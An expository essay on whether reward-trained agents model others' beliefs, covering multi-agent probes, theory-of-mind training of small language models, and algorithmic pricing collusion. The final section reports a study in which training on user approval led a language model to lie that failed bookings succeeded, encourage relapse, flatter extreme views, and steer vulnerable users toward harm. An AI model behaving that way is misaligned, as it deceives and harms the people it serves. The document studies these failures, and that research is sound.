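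Against this guard, a dash and a feint each work half the time. The dash is still worth 0.5, but the feint takes an extra move, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. An agent that represents the guard as reacting to what the guard sees should therefore dash on its first attempt. An agent using the four-number table feints, because the table doesn't account for the goggles.

Only the first attempt is informative, because an agent that trains against both kinds of guard can learn a separate habit for each colour, as with the lamp that showed whether escape was rewarded.

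Passing would show at most that the agent represents what the guard can see. To test for belief, we could let the guard see the agent step left, then cover the guard's eyes while the agent returns to the middle. An agent that represents the guard's false belief would expect the guard to stay at the left door. But so would an agent with the rule "guards stay on the side where they last saw me". Each new test rules out some of the simpler explanations, but a sceptic can usually think of another explanation.

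### Small agents that learn together

This question is easier to study in programs than in ravens, because researchers can examine what goes on inside a program. The simplest learners, such as the table-based programs in many pricing experiments, contain no model of an opponent. It is less clear whether neural networks contain one, and researchers began looking for such models in small networks in the late 2010s.

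Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to test this in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* Three agents moved around a flat space with three landmarks. They received more reward when every landmark had an agent close to it and less when they collided, so they had to divide the landmarks between them without communicating. Each agent was a network with two hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output). It had no memory and received only its own position and speed and the current positions of the other agents and the landmarks.

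After 100,000 training episodes, Matiisen and colleagues recorded activity in the agents' neural networks for 4,000 more. They trained a probe to predict from one agent's network activity which landmark another agent would end up at. The probe was right 50–70% of the time when it used the first hidden layer, compared with 33% by guessing. It was less accurate when it used the second layer or the raw input, and no better than chance when it used the agent's actions. Matiisen and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to model each other's intentions.

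This conclusion seems too strong. A network with no memory and no information about the other agents' speed could base its prediction only on the agents' current positions. The probe beat chance even at the first step, before anyone had moved, so it was probably detecting something like which agent was closest to which landmark. The probe's advantage over the raw input also does not show that training produced this information, because even an untrained network combines its inputs in ways that can make such patterns easier for a simple probe to find. The researchers did not report testing an untrained network.

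Matiisen and colleagues also tested how well agents worked with new partners. Agents trained in the standard way had developed favourite landmarks. In one run, the third agent took landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the group covered all three. The researchers then gave each agent two partners that always went straight to fixed landmarks, leaving one free. The third agent and its new partners covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes when landmark 3 was free, but in only 5% and 2% when landmark 1 or 2 was free. The agent had learned where to go with its old partners and could not adjust when new partners visibly went to different landmarks.

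The probe experiment used different agents, because the favourites made a partner's destination too easy to guess. These agents had trained with the order of their partners shuffled in every episode. Shuffling also helped with new partners, and the agents did about equally well with fixed partners and with each other. The study therefore does not show that agents whose activity reveals a partner's target fail with strangers.

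In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), Labash, Aru and colleagues turned Hare's chimpanzee experiment into a small grid world. A learning agent played the low-ranking animal. It earned 1,000 points for taking food that the dominant agent could not see, lost 1,000 for taking food in the dominant agent's view, and lost 0.1 for every step. The dominant agent did not learn. There were no barriers, so whether it saw the food depended only on its position and the direction it faced.

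Labash and colleagues trained four types of agent for 20 million steps each. The best type saw the world from its own viewpoint and chose moves such as "forward" and "left". It took the food in 93.4% of the cases where it should have, and left it in 99.3% of the cases where it should not have taken it. A type that saw the world as a fixed map and moved by compass directions took the food in only 32.6% of the cases where it should have. However, networks trained only to judge whether the dominant agent could see the food, without having to move, did better with the map than with the agent's own viewpoint. The map-based agent apparently had more difficulty using this information to move than extracting it.

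The result shows that reward can teach an agent to act on what another agent can see, but not that the agent represents seeing. Training could produce the same network if a floodlight that lit half the grid replaced the dominant agent, and the learning agent lost 1,000 points for taking lit food. Labash and colleagues cautiously called the ability "level 0" perspective taking, because the agents needed extensive training on the same task, while children and chimpanzees pass such tests without any.

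### Information that a network does not use

Labash and colleagues also used a probe. In three of the four types of agent, it could reliably decode from the network's activity whether the dominant agent saw the food. This shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. A network may carry information about another agent simply because it processes the positions from which a probe can derive that information.

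To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see whether the behaviour changes, as they did with the Sokoban agent's planned routes. For Labash's agent, they would alter its activity so that a probe reads "seen" when the food is out of the other agent's view, then check whether Labash's agent leaves the food alone. Neither study of small agents included such a test, so neither shows that its agent has a representation in the sense that matters for intent.

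Studies of language models provide better evidence that a model uses information about others' beliefs, at least when it answers questions. In studies surveyed by Hieu Minh Nguyen, in the volume edited by Alon and colleagues, probes could read from a model's activity what characters in a story believed. Shifting the activity in the directions the probes had found significantly changed how well the models answered questions about false beliefs. This does not show that reward produced the representation, because language models first learn from huge amounts of text about what people think.

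The survey also mentions that even a very small language model accurately represented beliefs from an all-knowing point of view. Doing so only requires tracking what is true in the story, so it is weak evidence of a theory of mind. Cases in which a character holds a false belief are more useful as tests.

### Rewarding correct answers about beliefs

Researchers have since tried to teach theory of mind to language models directly, by rewarding correct answers to questions about stories. In a typical story, someone moves an object, such as some beans, after another character has left the room. A first-order question would be "Where does Emma think the beans are?" A second-order question would be "Where does Jack think Emma thinks the beans are?" Higher-order questions add more people.

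In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, far smaller than the leading models, on each of the seven possible combinations of three question sets (Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM). The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for writing its reasoning and answer in the required format.

The model improved greatly on whatever it trained on. Training on FANToM, for example, raised its score on that set's yes-or-no questions from 27% to 91.5%. But on OpenToM, which Sarangi and Salam kept out of training, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the untrained model scored 59.2% when it reasoned before answering. The FANToM-trained model also did not improve at listing which characters knew a fact, although the conversations were of the same kind as in training.

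The Hi-ToM results were stranger. This table shows the scores before training and after training on the first three orders.

| Order of question | Untrained | Trained on orders 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Second | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| Third | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| Fourth (not in training) | 34.2% | 94.2% |

The trained model did best on the most complicated questions, which it had never practised. Anyone who worked through what each character believed would presumably find those the hardest. Sarangi and Salam suspected that the model was exploiting a pattern in the stories.

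*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that most Hi-ToM questions can be answered with the object's location at the moment the first person named in the question leaves the scene. For example, the answer to "Where does Nathan think Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are?" is where they were when Nathan left. This rule correctly answers 95% of all the questions and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones. A model that had learned it would do best on the hardest questions, as Sarangi and Salam's model did.

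Zhong and colleagues checked eight sets of questions for such shortcuts. They asked a language model to suggest rules, turned each rule into a short program, and flagged a set if any program scored at least 20 percentage points higher than guessing or always giving the most common answer. They also looked for clues to the answer in the wording. Four sets failed these checks, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training. In ExploreToM, two rules that ignore beliefs were enough to score 87%. Sarangi and Salam's models scored between 79% and 85% after training on a different sample from that set, so they could have reached those scores by learning only rules like these.

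Zhong and colleagues then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on sets that had passed the check, including OpenToM. They compared reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, with supervised training on the correct answers alone. The last row of the table shows the results of training on a flagged set instead.

| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | Supervised | Rewarded |
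|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | OpenToM | 46.4% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| OpenToM, first-order only | OpenToM, second-order | 45.7% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM (flagged) | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| ExploreToM (flagged) | Hi-ToM (flagged) | 43.6% | 34.2% | 35.3% |

The reasoning seems to matter. A model rewarded for answering OpenToM questions without first reasoning scored only 78.7%. When Zhong and colleagues gave the trained model's reasoning to the untrained model, with the final answer removed, the untrained model's score rose from 46.4% to 74.7%. The reasoning therefore contained much of what was needed to answer, though this does not prove that the trained model relied on it.

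They also made small changes to the stories that reversed the correct answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". The rewarded model's score on OpenToM fell from 89.1% to 81.2%, while the supervised model's fell from 83.1% to 66.0%. This tests whether a model's answers change when the relevant fact does, and the rewarded model's did so more reliably.

The two studies conflict much less than their titles suggest. Both found that training on flawed questions produces high scores that don't carry over to other question sets. Only the second study found improvement on other sets. Differences in training algorithms and settings probably don't explain this, because the second study's method also failed when the training questions were flawed. Sarangi and Salam showed only that their model learned no general ability from those three sets, not that small models can't learn one by reinforcement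 learning.

The evidence for a general ability is still modest. The rewarded model gained only 2.9 percentage points on ToMATO, the only unflagged set in the table that it had not trained on. Its larger gain on ExploreToM is hard to interpret, because rules that ignore beliefs also work there. Its best result on a new kind of question was 74.3% on second-order OpenToM, but this used the same type of story it had trained on, and the score was about 20 points below its first-order score. Zhong and colleagues also accept that their check may have missed some shortcuts.

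Both studies acknowledge another limitation, that answering questions about a character is different from acting on what someone believes. A model might correctly say that a guard thinks the agent is going left, yet fail to use this when choosing a door. Neither study rewarded a model for taking advantage of someone's mistake, although training can reward this when a grader is easy to fool.

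## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Sellers seem to benefit from anticipating how their rivals will set prices. If two shops both charge a high price, either can win customers by undercutting the other. A human shopkeeper usually holds back because they expect the rival to cut its price too, leaving both worse off. In 2020, economists reported that simple Q-learners also keep prices high by retaliating against price cuts. If they are right, a program with only a table of expected profits can learn behaviour very like making a threat.

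### Two sellers and 225 states

The best-known experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two Q-learners each sell a product that costs 1 to make. The products differ a little, so a seller that undercuts its rival wins many of the rival's customers but not all. When both charge the competitive price, about 1.47, neither could earn more in that period by changing only its own price. Their joint profit is highest when both charge the monopoly price, about 1.92.

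Each program chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. The state is the two prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states and each program has 3,375 action values to learn. The reward is the program's own profit, and the discount factor is 0.95. The programs start with no knowledge of the market and cannot communicate.

*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) examines the experiment using a version with only two prices, where the incentive to undercut is easiest to see. The table shows one seller's profit per period.

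| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.92 | 0.3375 | 0.1180 |
| Seller charges 1.47 | 0.3679 | 0.2229 |

A seller earns more in the current period by charging the low price, whatever its rival does, but both sellers earn more when both charge the high price than when both charge the low one. Suppose one seller undercuts, the rival responds by charging the low price for one period, and both then return to the high price. The seller that undercut gains 0.0304 in the first period and loses 0.1146 in the second, so even one period of retaliation would make the cut unprofitable.

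In the main experiment, two programs chose among 15 prices. They picked at random about 67% of the time after 100,000 periods of training, and about 2% of the time after a million. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and ended each one when neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. On average, the programs' final profits were 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The figure was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

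Calvano and colleagues did not treat high prices alone as proof that the programs were colluding. Economists define collusion as sellers keeping prices high because each would earn less by cutting them, given how the others would respond. If two programs keep prices high only because they have not learned that undercutting is profitable, they are making a mistake, and a firm would presumably replace them.

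Some results suggested that the prospect of future losses kept prices high. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that later profits counted for little, the programs' profits were only 16% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Programs with no memory of past prices, which therefore could not retaliate against a price cut, also earned little more than the competitive profit.

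### The forced price cut

The most influential evidence came from an experiment in which Calvano and colleagues forced one of two trained programs to cut its price for a single period, to whatever would earn it the most in that period. Both programs then followed their learned policies again. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, and the average loss was 3–4%.

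Calvano and colleagues called this a punishment followed by a gradual return to cooperation. They rejected the explanation that prices were just drifting back to a resting point after a disturbance, because after small cuts both programs went *below* the forced price before coming back up. That is odd for a system that is settling down but makes sense as a punishment. The program that had made the cut also kept its price low as soon as it regained control, which is consistent with it having learned that the rival would respond.

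In the two-price market, den Boer and colleagues constructed a pair of strategies that produces the same pattern without being a punishment scheme. Both sellers charge the low price after a period in which seller A has undercut seller B, and the high price otherwise. If someone forces A to undercut B once, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one, and A loses overall. But A never responds when B undercuts, so prices stay high only because B doesn't charge the low price in every period, which would earn it 0.3679 a period instead of 0.3375.

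Forcing B to cut as well would reveal the problem in this example. With 15 prices, there are many more departures to check, and the number of possible pairs of strategies has 530 digits. When den Boer and colleagues simulated Q-learners in the two-price market, both sellers ended up charging the high price about 75% of the time. However, only about 43% of the pairs had learned strategies that punish undercutting and that neither seller could gain by departing from.

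### An audit of frozen pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the 15-price market, then switched learning off and tested how the trained agents behaved. The pairs averaged 0.67, or a price of about 1.78, on a collusion index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

They first confirmed the original finding. After one algorithm was forced to cut its price, its rival's price fell in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. In 1,006 pairs, both prices then returned to their earlier levels, after about five periods on average.

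Next they forced one agent to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. A seller that does this loses customers to its rival, so the rival has nothing to punish. Yet the rival cut its price in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered just as they had after a cut. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already observed that price rises also set off price wars. This weakens the argument from small cuts, because prices can drop well below their starting point without any undercutting.

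Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also gave each agent a new opponent, a simple program that charges a cooperative price until a rival undercuts it, then charges the competitive price for ever. Of the 2,048 agents, 1,577 (77%) undercut it within four periods. An agent that expected rivals in general to retaliate would have had good reason not to. The test may be a little unfair, though, because if the opponent's price differed from the one an agent had settled on with its own partner, even an agent that had learned to punish might have treated the difference as a departure from that price and lowered its own.

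They then compared each agent's response to its rival's last price with the response that would earn the most in a single period. The rank correlation between the two averaged only 0.18, where 1 would mean that they always rise and fall together, and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents. This shows that the tables are disorderly away from the usual prices. It is weak evidence against punishment, because a seller punishing its rival may also depart from the most profitable short-term response.

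Once the two programs' tables are frozen, each pair of prices completely determines the next, so prices must eventually settle or repeat in a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs (89%), all 225 states led to the same final price or cycle, so prices were bound to return to their earlier high levels after a forced cut, as they would have after any other disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 92% of their sessions, but they took it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation.

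Having so few states only partly explains why prices returned. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same experiment on tables filled with random numbers, and prices returned exactly in only 70% of trials, after 14 periods on average. In trained pairs they returned in 99% of trials, after about five periods, and nearly always to a high price. Training had therefore made prices return quickly to a high level from almost any starting point.

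A table with 225 states is large enough to hold a punishment rule, so its size does not explain a failure to find one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed this by writing two such rules by hand. One charges the competitive price for as long as the rival undercuts, then returns to the high price. The other never returns to the high price after the rival undercuts, and it uses its own last price as a record that this has happened.

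### What a learned punishment looks like

Q-learners do sometimes learn a clear punishment rule. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, used a program that had learned one in a simpler market. Sellers choose one of six prices, from 0 to 5, and each of 60 customers buys from the cheaper seller if its price is no more than 4. The program charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 or both charged 1 in the last round, and otherwise charges 1. If the rival undercuts a price of 4, the program therefore charges 1 until both sellers have charged 1 in the same round, then returns to 4.

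This strategy is known as *win-stay, lose-shift*. A rival that undercuts it with a price of 3 earns 180 instead of 120 in that round, but only 30 instead of 120 in the next. The cut is a mistake for any rival that values a unit of profit next round at least two-thirds as much as a unit this round. The most successful programs in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) learned the same strategy.

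The program in this example would also produce two of the audit's results that seem to count against punishment. It would charge 1 after a rival raised its price to 5, and if two copies played each other, all 36 combinations of prices would lead back to 4. So these results show that the forced price cut was poor evidence of punishment, but not that the agents had learned no punishment rule. Stronger evidence comes from giving the agents new partners and from calculating what they could have gained by deviating.

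### New partners

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso randomly paired agents from different training runs, with learning still off, and averaged the results over all 225 starting states. The collusion index fell by 80%, from 0.669 to 0.134. In 7% of the 2,000 new pairs, prices ended up below the competitive level.

The index fell just as far, to 0.138, when the new partners came from pairs that had settled on the same high price. These agents had learned different ways of getting back to that price. The fall therefore didn't depend on partners being used to different high prices and each treating the other's as a departure.

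Calvano and colleagues also paired trained agents with new partners, but let them keep learning. Profits fell from 85% to about 20% of the way from competitive to monopoly levels, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. They too concluded that the coordination was almost entirely specific to each pair. An agent that had learned something general about competitors, such as that they tend to retaliate, should have been able to apply it to a new partner. These agents had instead learned to fit one partner's table. The landmark-seeking agents similarly failed with partners that went to unfamiliar places.

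### Deviations that nobody tries

The audit's results match Calvano and colleagues' finding that a single price cut doesn't pay. In 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92%), the losses in the following periods outweighed the immediate gain. This is the best evidence that the rival's response functions partly as a threat.

A test that forces a single price cut would miss a plan that exploits the rival through repeated cuts. Suppose both sellers normally earn 10 a period. A seller that cuts its price earns 11, but if it then follows its old policy, it earns 8, 8 and 9 before profits recover, so the cut lowers its total profit. Now suppose the seller could instead follow the cut with a different price that brings the rival's price straight back up, and earn 9.5 in that period. By alternating between these two prices, it would average 10.25 a period.

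Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate an agent's best plan exactly by freezing its partner's table, which left a problem with only 225 states. The best plan raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already doing as well as possible against their partners, and only one pair consisted of two such agents. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* describes a similar result, in which an algorithm learned to exploit a rival with a fixed strategy by using a more complicated deviation than a single undercut.

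This seems to conflict with the original paper, which reports that in about half of the sessions both programs responded optimally to each other along their usual path, and that the average loss from not doing so was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the original check as covering only a change to one price, after which the program returns to its learned policy. If they are right, both results can be true. They also retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, and the best plan still gained 10.4% on average. Five pairs are too few to estimate the gain with much confidence, but longer training clearly doesn't always remove it.

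The agents miss these gains because of how they explore. A Q-learner revises its estimate for a price only when it charges that price. Early in training it tries every price, but so does its rival, so its estimates are based on a rival that prices at random. By the time the rival's behaviour has settled, the agent rarely experiments. If it chooses at random in 1% of periods, it charges two particular unusual prices in a row about once in 2.25 million periods. Similarly, the guarded-room agent kept running for the door because it never explored.

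Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that sellers can get stuck in this way. Their programs start with tables full of zeros and experiment for a limited time, during which every seller may happen to charge the same high price. Each table then contains a positive value for that price and zero for the others, so the sellers keep charging it forever without learning that undercutting would be profitable. They can get stuck at the competitive price in the same way, so chance decides which price they end up charging. The proof follows one lucky sequence of choices, so it shows that this can happen but gives little indication of how often it does. Chica and colleagues also describe tables that do produce punishment.

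If pricing algorithms set high prices because they lack information about what other prices would earn, providing it should bring prices down. Den Boer and colleagues cite experiments by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes in which prices became competitive when the algorithms also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged, using what those prices would have earned.

High prices do not require retaliation. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, show that learners with no memory of past prices can keep returning to high prices through a process the paper calls *spontaneous coupling*. In the two-price market, it would work roughly as follows. While both sellers charge the high price, each estimates its value at about 0.3375. Occasionally one tries the low price and earns 0.3679, so its estimate for the low price rises until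 it switches. The other seller then earns only 0.1180 at the high price and soon switches too. Both now earn 0.2229, and their estimates for the low price fall. Because they rarely charge the high price, their estimates for it change slowly and still partly reflect the time when both were charging it. Eventually the high price has the higher estimate again, and both sellers return to it at about the same time.

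These sellers cannot threaten each other, because neither observes what the other did. Their mistakes coincide because each seller's profit depends on both prices. The cycle disappears if a learner updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed. Coupling isn't inevitable, since the memoryless programs that Calvano and colleagues tested did little to keep prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that something like coupling may explain how their pairs came to settle on high prices, though Banchio and Mantegazza analysed only learners without memory.

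These results give little reason to say that the agents in the audit threaten their rivals. Someone who makes a threat expects it to change what the other party does. A Q-learner has only an estimate of its own future profit for each price, and its response to a price cut does not make undercutting unprofitable for a rival that plans ahead. The rival's price cut does cost the other seller money, but the table of estimates that produces it is mostly left over from training.

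### A more advanced learner

The audit covers only programs that store their values in tables, and neural networks might do better. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a neural-network method called soft actor-critic in the same market. The program can choose any price within the range, and it experiments more where the best price is less clear. When it updates its profit estimate for one price, its estimates for similar prices change too. It can reach high prices in about 50,000 periods, while the Q-learners take roughly a million.

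Frick trained 100 pairs and ran the standard test on the frozen programs, forcing a price cut for one period. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests. In those cases, prices fell for one period and then gradually recovered. When the cut was profitable, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent. However, the programs were less successful at raising prices than the Q-learners, and on average got only about 30% of the way to monopoly profits.

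The 36% figure is evidence of learned punishment only when combined with high prices and the way prices moved after the cut. At the competitive price, a cut loses money whether or not anyone punishes it, and 41% of the cuts were already unprofitable after 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level.

Frick's most persuasive example is a map of one pair's prices. After a small deviation, prices returned to their high resting point. After a large one, they settled at a second resting point near the competitive price. The size of a deviation cannot make this difference when every state leads to the same place, as in most of the audit's pairs. Other pairs had one or two resting points.

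When Frick repeated the cut for five periods, 83% of the deviations that had been unprofitable stayed unprofitable, and one-period deviations to other prices did no better on average than the standard cut. But he did not calculate the best possible plan against a frozen rival or give the programs new partners. The Q-learners failed those tests, even though 92% of their pairs had passed the one-period test. The share of Frick's programs that could not gain from *any* deviation is therefore at most 36%, and could be much lower.

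He also mentions a different training method, proximal policy optimisation, which got more than 80% of the way to monopoly profits in about 5,000 periods. Programs trained this way charged high prices whatever the rival did and never punished it, so a better learning method can produce higher prices without anything that resembles a threat.

### Petrol stations in Germany

All of this happened in simulated markets. The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Nobody published which stations had adopted it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices (*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2024). Most of the changes came at about the time the software became available.

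Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so Assad and her co-authors used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its individual stations. In the working-paper version, they report that adoption raised margins by 9% at stations with local competitors and had no such effect at stations without any. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, but rose by 28% if both did.

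This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helps a station predict demand, because a station that adopts it alone should then benefit too. The pattern suggests that the programs weaken competition when competing stations use them, but it doesn't show how, or whether the programs learned from reward at all. Chica and colleagues point to theoretical work in which simple pricing rules that don't learn from reward also raise prices.

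The timing also fits the simulations poorly. According to Frick, the petrol stations' margins took a couple of years to rise, and their prices changed about once an hour. At that rate, the million periods that the Q-learners needed would take about 114 years, and even Frick's 50,000 periods would take nearly six. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the experiments with new partners suggest that much of what it learned there would be useless against a real competitor. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of available prices from 15 to 200 without training for longer, the collusion index fell from 0.64 to 0.23.

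People can also stop a pricing program from keeping prices high. Normann and colleagues let participants in a laboratory market hand their pricing over to the program that plays win-stay, lose-shift, or use it as an adviser. Between 45% and 86% did so, depending on the round and the conditions. But some overrode its advice, others undercut it, and by the last of five games prices were higher in the markets where nobody could use the program.

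### What counts as an agreement

Competition law in the United States and the European Union generally allows a firm to charge a high price and to take its rivals' prices into account. The rules against cartels forbid agreements and similar forms of coordination between firms. When sellers keep prices high just by watching and responding to each other, economists call it *tacit collusion*, and the law mostly tolerates it. According to Calvano and colleagues, this is partly because people find it very hard to collude without talking, and partly because a remedy is hard to devise.

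Firms using these programs would be difficult to prosecute under such rules, because each firm told its own program to maximise profit and neither the firms nor the programs exchanged messages. A court could not easily find an agreement even if the programs had learned a perfect punishment scheme. The audit therefore changes little about who is liable under existing law, but it matters for proposals to extend the law to algorithms.

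If legislators defined algorithmic collusion as a learned scheme of rewards and punishments, the definition would probably exclude most of the pairs in the audit, even though they charge almost as much as a cartel would. It would also exclude sellers whose prices are high because of spontaneous coupling, and programs that charge a high price whatever their rivals do. A rule based on effects would cover all of these, but a regulator would then have to decide how high a price is too high, which competition authorities usually try to avoid.

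The choice of remedy also depends on how the prices stay high. Fining a firm for its program's threats makes little sense if the program makes none. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that changing which programs face each other destroys coordination between programs that have stopped learning. Programs that are still learning can rebuild it, so a regulator would have to keep repeating this remedy. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) instead proposes adding a penalty to the learning rule, although the right size of the penalty depends on the market.

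As Calvano and colleagues note, an authority that suspects collusion can demand a copy of the pricing program and test it in a simulation of the market, an advantage it never had with people. The audit suggests that the authority should test how the program responds not only to a forced price cut but also to price rises, unfamiliar partners and the most profitable deviation it can find.

Cases in which competitors buy their pricing from the same supplier are different, because they involve contracts and human decisions that can be examined. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, the US Department of Justice argued that competing hotels had delegated their pricing to the same provider. Senator Amy Klobuchar's Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, introduced in January 2024, was aimed mainly at such arrangements. The bill would have banned pricing algorithms that facilitate collusion by using competitors'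 non-public data, and let enforcers audit pricing algorithms. The ban would not have covered two Q-learners that observe only each other's public prices, though the audits might have helped to find them.

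## Language models trained by reward

Before reward training begins, a language model has already learned far more than a pricing algorithm, which starts with an empty table and learns about its rival only through its own profits. Developers first train the language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, including stories about con artists, advice for examiners and essays about AI systems that seek reward. Keeping track of what people want and believe improves these predictions, so the model can describe a gullible customer or a strict examiner before it has dealt with either. Alex Turner conceded in 2025 that the model may also already have thoughts about reward, which reward training could then strengthen.

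The reinforcement learning that follows works much like REINFORCE. In a common version, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. This process can't reinforce an answer that the model never produces, so reward mostly selects among things the model can already do.

The feinting agent's table had no entry for the guard's beliefs, but a language model probably has some representation of what a user or a grader believes. Researchers therefore have to find out whether training has connected that representation to what the model does, which is difficult.

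### Traits that spread along with reward

Training can spread behaviour that the reward ignores. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that such behaviour follows the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average of a trait changes between generations. For any trait that an observer can read off the text of an answer, the equation reduces to

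change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s

Here s is how much of the trait an answer shows, and a training step multiplies that answer's probability by ω. If answers with the trait tend to gain probability, the trait becomes more common, whatever the reason for the gain.

Suppose a model answers sums that come with a hint from the user, and the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. The hint is usually right, so answers that follow it are right more often. One training step might have these effects:

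| Kind of answer | Share before | Multiplied by | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the hint, right | 40% | 1.2 | 48% |
| Follows the hint, wrong | 10% | 0.7 | 7% |
| Ignores the hint, right | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Ignores the hint, wrong | 30% | 0.7 | 21% |

The share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to 55%, although nobody rewarded the model for following it.

Soubki and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a small model with half a billion parameters. The sums were multiple-choice, and the hint was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. They then tested the models on sums with wrong hints, and models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost all of them.

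A model that is poor at arithmetic could learn to trust hints that are right half the time, because a random guess among four options is right only a quarter of the time. It could do this without representing the person who gave the hints, so the behaviour that Soubki and colleagues call sycophancy may not involve a wish to please.

Some learned habits have no evident purpose. In 2026, users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem*, OpenAI traced this to the optional "Nerdy" personality, for which it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. The deflationary view seems right here, because the history of reward explains the goblins without supposing that the model was trying to achieve anything.

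### Training on users' approval

Flattery and lies are harder cases, because they do benefit the model that produces them. Companies have a commercial interest in training chatbots on user approval, which costs nothing to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of training to see what a model might learn from it.

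The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users and rated the replies, except in one setting where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings because Llama's were not realistic enough. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, picked the best- and worst-rated ones, and trained the model to write more replies like the best and fewer like the worst. They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

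In the first of four settings, users described a temptation, such as going back to heroin, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them. In the second, users asked for a booking, but the tool returned an error that only the model could see. In the third, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping an essential medicine, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they had gone ahead. In the fourth, users asked about politics and liked replies that agreed with them.

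The original model behaved well in almost all of these conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use, told users that failed bookings had gone through, left out the dangers of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political opinions.

To prevent this, Williams and colleagues had another model remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. In the booking setting, the trained model no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of making them, for example by suggesting that watching several films with subtitles would be tiring. The filter removed the lies and let the discouragement through, so selection among the remaining replies explains the change without any plan to get round the filter, although an observer could easily infer one.

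### Two users in a hundred

Most people trying to stay off heroin would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first setting with a mixture of users, of whom as few as 2% rewarded harmful replies. They also gave the model a short history of each user, with clues to whether that user would reward such replies. The model learned to give harmful replies to these vulnerable users and to behave appropriately with the rest.

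Training can teach a model to give harmful replies to vulnerable users even if they are a small minority, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. Harmful replies please 90% of them and 10% of other users, while good advice pleases 40% of them and 80% of other users. Good advice for everyone then pleases 79.2% of users, harmful replies for everyone please 11.6%, and harmful replies for only the vulnerable users, with good advice for the rest, please 80.2%. This last approach beats good advice for everyone by only one percentage point overall, but by 50 points among vulnerable users. If the model can tell which conversations are with vulnerable users, training can change its replies there without affecting the others.

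Williams and colleagues illustrated the result by giving a trained model the same message with two different histories. In the message, a chef called Mateo wrote that he had shouted at his sous chef and snapped at his wife, and asked for help with his anger. When the history described him as independent, the model praised his honesty and offered to look for the causes of his anger. When the history described him as gullible, the model blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

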